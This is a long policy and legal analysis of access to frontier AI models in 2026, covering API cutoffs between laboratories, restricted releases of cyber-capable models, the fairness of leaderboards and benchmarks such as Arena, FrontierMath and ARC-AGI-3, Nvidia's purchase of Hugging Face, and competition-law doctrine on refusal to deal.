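Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own API access to Claude. According to Notebookcheck, which cites a report in Wired, Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been "using our coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5", which it considered a breach of its ban on building competing products. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal test tools to compare the models' coding, creative writing and responses on safety.

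OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. OpenAI was using Claude while it prepared a competing product, which Anthropic's clause forbids. But most laboratories compare their models with competitors' before release, and if Anthropic evenly enforced a rule against this, it would affect nearly every serious competitor.

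Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, so the dispute was about where comparison ends and development begins. That line is hard to draw because a developer that learns where a rival's model does better will naturally try to close the gap. OpenAI's immediate loss was small, since it had its own models. A newcomer that was cut off would have lost a way to find out how far behind it was, and would have had no access of its own to withdraw in return.

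### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

Cursor is another coding tool that offers several laboratories' models. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy its parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's laboratory xAI in February, and Fortune (2026) described the purchase as a way to compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar tools from Microsoft and Google. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) reported that by the time the deal closed on 14 August, Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX.

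OpenAI gave notice on 28 August. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company proposed to shut off its models in Cursor on 12 November and said it would supply no future models in the meantime. That excluded Astra, its next flagship. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave two examples:

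- Twitter, after Musk bought it, broke the terms of a contract with OpenAI. That dispute was itself about access, since Musk had cut off OpenAI's use of Twitter's data.
- xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service, as Musk admitted under oath in 2026. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI Will Pull Its Models From Cursor Due To SpaceXAI Acquisition*, what he admitted was that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models.

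OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything. Constantin noted that both examples concern earlier conduct by other companies, although SpaceX now owns them. An OpenAI executive summed up the reason as trust, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract if the other gets a new owner. OpenAI states that its custom agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. The contract is not public, and OpenAI did not say how long it had. The cutoff date fell exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, which would fit a 90-day limit. With such a clause, OpenAI didn't need to prove that anyone had broken the terms.

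Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026). Truell had reason to play down the loss, and traffic share is a poor measure of how much those developers pay or how much they would mind losing the models. But if the figure is roughly right, Cursor could have survived the cutoff, whereas a tool that relied on OpenAI for most of its traffic would have had to accept almost any terms.

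Each stage left Cursor and its users with different options.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|
| June | SpaceX agrees to buy Anysphere | Ask OpenAI to waive the clause, or sign up other suppliers before the sale closes |
| 14 August | The sale closes and OpenAI may cancel | Offer OpenAI new safeguards |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice and withholds new models | Negotiate and steer users to other models; developers can use their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud |
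| 12 November | OpenAI extends access instead of ending it | Keep the service running, without a firm date to plan around |
| 2 December | OpenAI and SpaceX announce a new agreement | Accept tighter limits on the use of outputs |

The law gave Cursor little to add to this list. The EU Data Act's switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, as Constantin pointed out, but not customers whose provider drops them. Whether the cutoff could have broken competition law would have depended partly on how easily Cursor could replace OpenAI's models.

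Other laboratories could gain from the dispute. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the compute available for Claude in Cursor, Business Today reported.

OpenAI announced the reversal in a post on X on 2 December, saying that the two teams had "made important technical progress that will allow us to keep our models available" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build two days earlier. The agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

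OpenAI has not explained why it was firm in August and accommodating in December, as the French technology site Clubic observed. Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted revenue from a popular coding tool before its planned stock market listing, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect its $60 billion purchase. SpaceX might also want OpenAI to rent its data centres, as Anthropic reportedly does for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX sells compute to other AI companies, including Reflection AI in a deal worth up to $6.3 billion, according to the news digest NeuronFeed, but nobody has confirmed that compute was part of the bargain with OpenAI.

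### When only chosen users get the strongest models

Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor each lost access or faced losing it. Laboratories also withhold some capabilities from the general public from the start. They use this practice, called restricted release, most for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The argument is that people who defend computer systems should have such a model before attackers do.

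In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it had chosen. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the preview generally available.

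Anthropic did not simply shut out its rivals, since Google was a partner, but its choice still favoured established companies. The named partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies. A small start-up competing with them could not buy the same model, though it might have been just as careful with it. But Anthropic had to choose quickly, and an organisation whose software runs on millions of machines can use the model to fix more flaws than a start-up can.

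OpenAI has relied more on applications. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which individuals verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of a team. In April it said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. NeuronFeed reported that OpenAI later put a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, into limited release alongside a partner programme called Daybreak.

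OpenAI delayed Astra's release and placed a lasting restriction on its cyber functions. It slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the critical threshold in its safety framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI began supplying the model to enterprise customers with Daybreak access on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, and also through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. OpenAI kept the full set of cyber functions for a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. It continued the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber in November.

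The restriction on functions is easier to justify than a restriction on the whole model, because companies can still use Astra to draft contracts or write ordinary software, and only the dangerous functions require vetting. Even a short head start for selected customers can matter, since a few days with a much better coding model may be enough to win a contract from a competitor. A head start of several months would be a much greater advantage.

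The schemes vary in how well they meet the five tests of fair access. Applicants can read about identity checks and prepare for them. When a laboratory instead invites a group of partners, an organisation left out cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or was never considered. OpenAI's description of Astra's first customers as "select organisations" leaves the same uncertainty. A laboratory could fix much of this without helping attackers by publishing its minimum security requirements and the number of organisations it has admitted, and by letting a reviewer from outside the sales team reconsider refusals.

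When a government approves a model's customers, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it can refuse an applicant that the laboratory is willing to serve.

### Telling a real ground from a pretext

A laboratory can have a sound reason to refuse a rival and also profit from the refusal, so its commercial interest alone proves little. Outsiders need to know whether the laboratory would have treated a customer that was not a competitor in the same way. The laboratory holds most of the evidence, and a customer usually sees it only if a court or an authority orders the laboratory to produce it.

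The best evidence of distillation is in the usage records, which would show whether the customer sent far more requests than its product needed, or requests unrelated to its product. In Cursor's case, the concern was reasonable. OpenAI had more than a suspicion about the new owner, because Musk had admitted the earlier breach under oath. SpaceX was also training models with Cursor, whose software handles the answers that developers receive.

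Ending the contract would not have removed the risk that SpaceX could collect the answers from OpenAI's models. Developers could have kept using the models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the answers would still have passed through SpaceX's software. OpenAI would have gained a direct contract with each developer and the ability to close individual accounts. Limits on volume, a ban on storing outputs and regular inspections might have dealt with the risk better, and a laboratory that sincerely fears distillation can be expected to consider them before it ends a contract.

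The December agreement may contain such terms. If it does, that suggests OpenAI's concern was real and the two companies found a technical solution. The history of Musk's companies had not changed since August, so either the safeguards or the commercial terms must have improved enough to change OpenAI's mind. Publishing the safeguards without the price would help outsiders judge which.

**Breach of terms.** When many customers break the same clause, a laboratory can choose whom to punish, so how it treated others who did the same thing is useful evidence. Anthropic's complaint against OpenAI would look selective if it had let other laboratories test Claude against their unreleased models, but like ordinary enforcement if it had warned or suspended them as well. Timing and procedure matter too. Anthropic acted shortly before GPT-5 came out, when OpenAI's use of Claude was most relevant to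 the alleged breach and cutting it off was also most convenient for Anthropic. A laboratory mainly concerned with compliance would normally describe the breach and give the customer a chance to stop, unless the harm was urgent.

**Misuse.** A real safety restriction should depend on the danger. The limits on Astra's cyber functions meet this standard because they apply to ordinary customers whether or not they compete with OpenAI. They would seem less justified if OpenAI let its own security products use functions that it refused to equally careful competitors.

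OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for Astra when it withheld the model from Cursor, but the safety argument is weaker here. Anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription was due to get Astra within days, so the danger cannot have come from the model itself. OpenAI might answer that misuse is harder to spot when an intermediary stands between it and the people who write the prompts. That is a fair point, but it also applies to other companies that resell OpenAI's models, and it would be more convincing if OpenAI had asked all of them for the same safeguards.

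**Scarce capacity.** A laboratory can support a claim of scarce capacity with figures for how much compute it had and how it divided it. A shortage would normally affect customers of similar size in similar ways, with some allowance for long contracts. The Windsurf cut fails this check on the available facts, since Anthropic's complaint about OpenAI was unrelated to capacity and access returned once OpenAI was no longer involved.

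Anthropic's later treatment of Cursor also shows that supplying a rival's coding tool is evidently not odd in itself. In August 2026 Anthropic offered Cursor more compute just after the tool had passed to SpaceX, another developer of competing models. Anthropic had reason to be generous, as it could win the users OpenAI was giving up, and SpaceX was reportedly renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

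## Who controls the public tests by which newcomers are judged?

A newcomer with enough compute and a working model still has to convince people that the model is good. Few buyers have time to test dozens of models, so many start with public scores, and investors can do the same. An established laboratory can rely on its reputation if its model scores poorly, but a newcomer often has little to show besides its scores.

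A few private organisations produce the scores that people quote most. Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known leaderboard. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of mostly secret mathematics problems. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and much of the data that people use to compare them. These organisations mostly measure ability or popularity, while much of the safety testing takes place inside laboratories.

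Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026. Arena sells laboratories like those it ranks, and other businesses, a service that shows in detail how users rate their models. By June, this service was earning $100 million a year. OpenAI, Google and xAI use Arena's evaluations to refine their models, according to Pulse 2.0's *LMArena*.

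### How Arena ranks models

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that assigns each AI model a strength. A model's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a model with a strength of 3 should beat a model with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Arena converts the strengths into points, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their matchups.

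The scores are reliable only if they come from a fair sample of battles. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices broke this condition in favour of a few large companies. They studied about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in too few battles. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

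Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many unreleased models on Arena under invented names and then published the score of only the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 such variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. Google tested 10. Reka, a start-up, tested one, and the researchers found none from university laboratories.

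The large developers also received much more of the data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of it from battles involving its models, and OpenAI received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, but a Reka model never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, though 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This happened to a slightly larger share of open models (88% or 89%) than of proprietary ones (80%).

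A developer that runs its model through its own API sees every question Arena's visitors ask it. This data is useful because questions recur, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. On a set of Arena-style questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against one of Meta's small models, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. That version scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, so its gain on Arena-style questions did not come from broader knowledge.

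### Why the best of many tries scores too high

Private testing can raise a score even if the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and each test comes out either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal chance. A developer that tests once gets 1200 on average. A developer that enters the same model twice and publishes the better result gets 1190 only if both tests come out low, which happens one time in four, so its average is 1205. With five tries of the same model, the average is above 1209.

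Real errors vary more smoothly, so the best result keeps rising with the number of tries. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 tries will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A newcomer that entered once, with a model whose true score is 1210, would then usually rank below the laboratory's model, whose true score is 1200.

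Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were all around 20 points or more, roughly consistent with the 10-point standard deviation above.

Their simulation is less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Errors of 10 points are too small to produce either gain. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants needs a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the variants themselves would have to differ greatly in quality.

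### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of the study. It said the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread and that Arena's own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A standard deviation of five points would produce a gain of that size, so the two sides largely disagree about how noisy the scores are. Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, but a developer that publishes its best result benefits from this kind of noise.

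Arena has a better argument about what happens after release, because it keeps collecting votes, which gradually correct the error. If 3,000 votes put a model at 1220 and its true score is 1200, another 3,000 votes would bring it down to about 1210, and 27,000 would bring it to about 1202. But the error is largest at launch, when customers and journalists are paying the most attention.

Fresh votes don't remove the advantage of choosing between variants that really differ. Arena considers this choice a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But a newcomer that can afford to train only one version has no variants to choose between, and the version visitors prefer may not be the best at anything else. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said it would tighten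 its rules and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

On access, Arena said that any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had entered four private variants for the study's experiments, and the policy does little for developers that haven't heard of it. The dispute over data shares was partly about definitions. Arena put open models at 40.9% of battles, while Singh and colleagues counted open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and their figures add up to 38.6%.

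### What Arena has changed

Arena has since adopted some of the study's five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's rules as of late October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers receive private results privately and can withdraw a variant, but they can't stop the test of a public model. |
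| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No published limit beyond the capacity of Arena's system |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | Not adopted |
| Give more battles to models whose scores are least certain | Public models typically have an equal chance of selection, though Arena can adjust this |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Under the September 2025 rules of Arena, then called LMArena, a model's chance of being selected for a battle still rose with its score, so the leading models collected the most data. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* made the chances roughly equal but still allowed extra battles for new and leading models.

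Arena now marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A developer that wants an Arena score at an early release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. Every listed model must also stay available for at least 30 days, which is easy for a large laboratory but a real expense for a start-up that rents compute by the hour. The October rules also limit the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models", which appears to exclude newcomers whose products run on another company's model.

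Arena can also move a newcomer's rank by changing what it measures. In September 2026, it revised how it scores models' responses to correction to give them credit for being right the first time. Arena said the old method had missed an advantage of the newest frontier models. The change is sensible, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains it publicly, but newcomers had no vote on it.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

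Secret questions avoid some of these problems, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. But someone has to pay for writing them, and a single FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath for its o3 model. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch would use them. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the group should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, especially with the mathematicians.

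OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke the agreement. But a laboratory that can read the solutions can work out why its model failed, or notice that the answer key is wrong, while a newcomer sees only its score. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

The main safeguard is the set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI can't see. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, Epoch would have reason to suspect that OpenAI had used its access. Epoch also now discloses the funding on its benchmark page and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. These measures make the conflict easier to see, but it remains because OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the current set of 338 problems. The test would be fairer to newcomers if several laboratories shared the cost and none saw the questions.

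### When the testing software decides the score

A tester needs software, called a harness, to pass questions to a model, keep track of its work and collect its answers. In September 2026, the harness made a difference of 37 percentage points to one model's result.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra on the same set of private games:

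- 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.
- 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

Astra did better with the adapter at its lowest reasoning setting (96.7%) than with the Standard harness at its highest. OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official software understated its models' performance.

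The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the adapter gives a better idea of what customers can get from OpenAI's own tools. It is misleading to mix the two scores, as many people did when they compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this mistake. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results.

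Labels don't help a newcomer that hasn't built comparable features, since an adapter can use only what the developer already has. A newcomer could write its own harness, but the result may not count. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running with Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, against an official 30.16%. The claim comes from the toolkit's makers and ARC Prize has not verified it. Buyers have good reason to trust a vendor's own figure less.

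### What a full run costs

ARC Prize also published the costs of Astra's runs, which ranged from about $17,000 to about $50,000. It tested six levels of reasoning effort with each harness, and the twelve runs together cost about $359,000. That is nearly half the price of the hypothetical six-week training run on 256 accelerators, at the six-week reserved rate.

These figures are for a demanding test and an expensive model, so a newcomer with a small model would normally pay much less. It could reduce the cost further by publishing one run instead of twelve, but a single run is less reliable, and a developer usually needs results on several benchmarks. Software also affects the cost. Astra's 62.7% score cost $26,000 and its 99.9% score cost $19,000, so a developer without an adapter may pay more for a worse score.

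Arena's visitors provide the questions and judgments for free. This makes it especially valuable to newcomers with little money, and makes unequal treatment there more harmful.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Newcomers that publish their weights usually want them on Hugging Face, where developers look for models to download and try. More than 200,000 companies use the site, which hosts more than three million models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investors would receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who stay would receive up to about $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*.

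Nvidia sells the chips that run most of these models and develops its own open-weight models, called Nemotron. After the purchase, it would own the site where its models compete with newcomers' models and where rival chip designers show developers how to use their hardware.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder", as well as other companies' clouds and chips. He said that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use the site. Sceptics replied that Nvidia could keep these promises and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. The promises also don't cover how the site chooses which models to show first, which matters more to an unknown developer than permission to upload.

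The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The inquiry may not lead to any action. It is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that also covers its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software that helps run supercomputers. Some specialists worried then about losing access to the software, and Nvidia made a similar promise to keep it open.

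Huang resigned in November over revelations about his private life, and for a few days it was unclear whether his successor would keep his word. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company would keep supporting open-source AI whoever ran Nvidia, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. Huang returned after eleven days, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang*.

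The purchase is due to close in the first half of 2027, so competition authorities may still have time to seek binding conditions. Chinese regulators set such conditions when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, and in 2025 they made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. Nvidia said the finding concerned its compliance with US export controls. Two of the seven conditions were secret. That would be a poor model for Hugging Face, because newcomers can't complain about a breach of terms they haven't seen.

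## When does competition law require a company to share?

Competition law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with, so a laboratory that turns away a start-up usually does not break it, even if the two are rivals. Europe and the United States both make exceptions for companies with great market power. American courts have kept their exception narrow, while the EU's highest court widened its exception for digital platforms in 2025.

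The rule protects property and freedom of contract, and it also preserves the incentive to invest. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a model that has an even chance of success. A successful model would earn it $2.4 billion and a failure nothing, so the average return is $1.2 billion and the project is worth the risk. If the law made the laboratory share a successful model with rivals, and this cut its earnings to $1.8 billion, the average return would fall to $900 million and the laboratory wouldn't build the model. The project would still go ahead if rivals paid enough in fees to keep the earnings from a success above $2 billion.

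The argument for an exception is known as the essential-facilities doctrine. If one company owns a bridge, port or network that its rivals need and cannot build themselves, it can shut them out of every business that depends on that facility without offering customers anything better. Under the doctrine, the owner should then have to share on reasonable terms. The legal dispute is mostly about how badly the rivals must need the facility.

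### Europe: dominance and the Bronner conditions

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, though holding one is lawful. A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to competitors and customers. To assess dominance, an authority works out which products customers treat as substitutes, then looks at the company's share of that market and how easily others could enter it. EU courts normally take a lasting share above 50% as evidence of dominance, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. A company that isn't dominant can refuse access to anyone without breaching Article 102.

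The leading case on refusal began with a newspaper. Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had 3.6% of Austria's daily newspaper circulation. His much larger competitor, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide home-delivery service for papers, and he wanted it to carry his. In 1998 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set conditions that he could not meet. In *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, Fahraeus and Preti (2026) list them as follows:

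- The facility is indispensable to the applicant's business.
- The refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the applicant.
- The owner has no objective justification for refusing.

The Court held that Bronner could still sell his paper by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. It was not enough that he was too small to afford his own delivery service. He had to show that a second service would not be viable even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's. A start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model faces the same difficulty, because several larger companies have trained one.

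### When the thing refused is intellectual property

Competition law requires a company to license a copyright or reveal a trade secret only if refusing would also prevent the applicant from offering a new product that customers want. An applicant that would just copy the owner's product doesn't qualify. The CJEU developed this condition in *Magill* (1995), where broadcasters refused to license their programme listings to the publisher of a weekly television guide, and restated it in *IMS Health* (2004), which concerned a copyrighted way of dividing Germany into areas for reporting drug sales.

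The General Court, which sits below the CJEU, relaxed these conditions in 2007. Microsoft had withheld information that rival makers of server software needed for their products to work smoothly with Windows on office computers. The court accepted that the information was indispensable because rivals needed it to compete on an equal footing. It also found it sufficient that the refusal threatened all effective competition, even though a few struggling rivals remained.

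For AI, the distinction matters most when a newcomer asks for a model's weights. The weights are the laboratory's most valuable secret, so the intellectual-property cases are the natural starting point. A newcomer that asks only to buy answers through an API can argue for an easier test, because the weights stay secret.

### Access on bad terms

Slovak Telekom, formerly the country's telephone monopoly, owned the lines into people's homes. Telecoms rules required it to let rivals use them, and the Commission found that it had done so on unfair terms. The CJEU held in 2021 that the Commission did not have to prove that access was indispensable to rivals. This proof is usually required to avoid forcing a company to deal with its rivals, but the telecoms rules already required Slovak Telekom to do so.

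The CJEU treated offering bad terms as different conduct from refusing access. This helps an applicant such as Quillon, the invented start-up that waited four months for a higher usage limit, because it already has an API account and would be complaining about its terms. If the laboratory were dominant, Quillon would have to show that the terms could harm competition, but not that it had no alternative to the laboratory's API.

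The law is less settled when a company stops supplying an existing customer. Wolters Kluwer's *Android Auto* traces the first departure from *Bronner* to *Van den Bergh Foods*, an ice-cream case. There, the EU courts required indispensability only if intervention would force a company to transfer an asset or contract with parties it had not chosen. Arguably, a laboratory has already chosen a customer it has supplied for years. Legal scholars disagree about whether ending supply should face a different test from never starting it.

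### Android Auto

In 2018 the Italian energy company Enel launched an app, now called JuicePass, that drivers use to find and book charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google replied that it accepted only media and messaging apps from other companies. According to Fahraeus and Preti, it offered instead to put Enel's data into Google Maps or to let Enel write separate apps for each car maker. Enel pointed out that Android Auto already displayed Google's own Maps and Waze, which were neither media nor messaging apps.

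When Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021, it still worked within the older doctrine and found Android Auto indispensable to developers of apps for drivers, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Essential Facility Doctrine and Google Android Auto* (2025). Google had a good counterargument, because drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without Android Auto and rival apps were also managing without it, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) notes.

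The CJEU avoided the problem in February 2025 by holding that Enel did not need to prove indispensability, because Google had built Android Auto for other companies to use as well as for its own business. The Court reasoned that opening such a platform to one more user interferes less with the owner's property and does not fundamentally change the economic model behind its investment. Google's refusal could be abusive even if access would only make the app more attractive to consumers, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025).

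The law firm briefing Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) sets out what an authority must still show:

- The platform's owner is dominant.
- It has refused access.
- The refusal can exclude, obstruct or delay a product that competes, at least potentially, with something the owner supplies or could supply.
- The conduct falls outside normal competition on the merits and can harm consumers.

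The authority does not have to define the affected market precisely. The applicant's continued success without access does not prove that the refusal was lawful, because the applicant might have grown faster with access. But together with other facts, that success can be evidence that the refusal could not cause harm.

### Reasons to refuse, and the right to charge

A dominant owner may refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it is technically impossible. Google could not refuse merely because it had no template, the software kit that makes a type of app work on a car's screen. It had to develop one within a reasonable time. A shortage of staff or a hard technical problem can justify a delay, but the owner has to prove it. The authority must then show why the justification fails.

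The owner may also charge for the work. According to the press release, the factors in setting the fee are the applicant's needs, the actual cost of development, and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit. So the owner may recover more than its cost. In the billion-dollar example, a laboratory that could recover only what it spent on the successful model would have nothing to cover the risk of failure, and might not start the project.

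Tero Louko, a Google in-house lawyer, defended the company in a comment on Chillin'Competition's blog post *How Android Auto reshapes the law of refusal to deal* (2025). He wrote that only 0.04% of cars in Italy were electric when Enel asked, and that Google wanted to spend its limited resources on app types every driver could use. He said the template took almost a year and delayed that other work. This is a fair description of the burden of forced sharing. But another reader replied that the Court had found no evidence in the file of competing requests, which weakens the claim that Google was simply handling requests in turn.

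Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, upheld the decision against Google in October 2025 but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. An internal document suggested that Google had excluded JuicePass as a matter of policy, not for security. The judges also considered how much Enel needed Android Auto, and concluded that the phone app was a poor substitute because drivers could use it only when the car was stationary. Fahraeus and Preti take this as a sign that indispensability still matters when judges assess the effects of a refusal. If they are right, an applicant with good alternatives may still lose its case.

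### How far does the judgment reach?

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a competition law scholar, argues in Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (II)* (2025) that the CJEU changed the law more than it admitted. In *Magill*, the broadcasters were already licensing their listings to newspapers, and in *Bronner*, Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's paper. Both facilities were partly open, yet the Court still required proof that access was indispensable. Ibáñez Colomo believes that Bronner would now win without that proof, because a company that has opened a facility to outsiders for one purpose can no longer rely on the indispensability condition when someone asks to use it for another.

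One reader replied that this is sensible because Google invested in the platform as a whole and could otherwise escape the law by dividing it into open and closed parts. Another asked whether dominant companies would now keep new platforms closed. Ibáñez Colomo thought that was hard to predict, and that such an effect might be hard to detect.

It is also hard to decide when a platform is "open". Before the judgment, the law firm Linklaters complained that platforms can be open to different degrees and that more apps do not always make a platform better. Fahraeus and Preti add that platforms change. The first iPhone, in 2007, ran no apps from outside developers. They doubt that anyone would now build a digital platform without third parties. If they are right, almost no digital platform could claim the protection of *Bronner*. They want the judgment limited to digital platforms, though they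 concede that the CJEU's wording on open infrastructure is general.

### Why American law is narrower

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids companies to monopolise a market, but having a monopoly and charging high prices are both legal. Four Supreme Court cases set the limits on when a company may refuse to do business with another.

The general rule comes from *Colgate* (1919), where the Court held that a seller may decide for itself whom to deal with, as long as it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. The government had prosecuted Colgate, a soap maker, after it refused to supply shops that sold below the prices it wanted.

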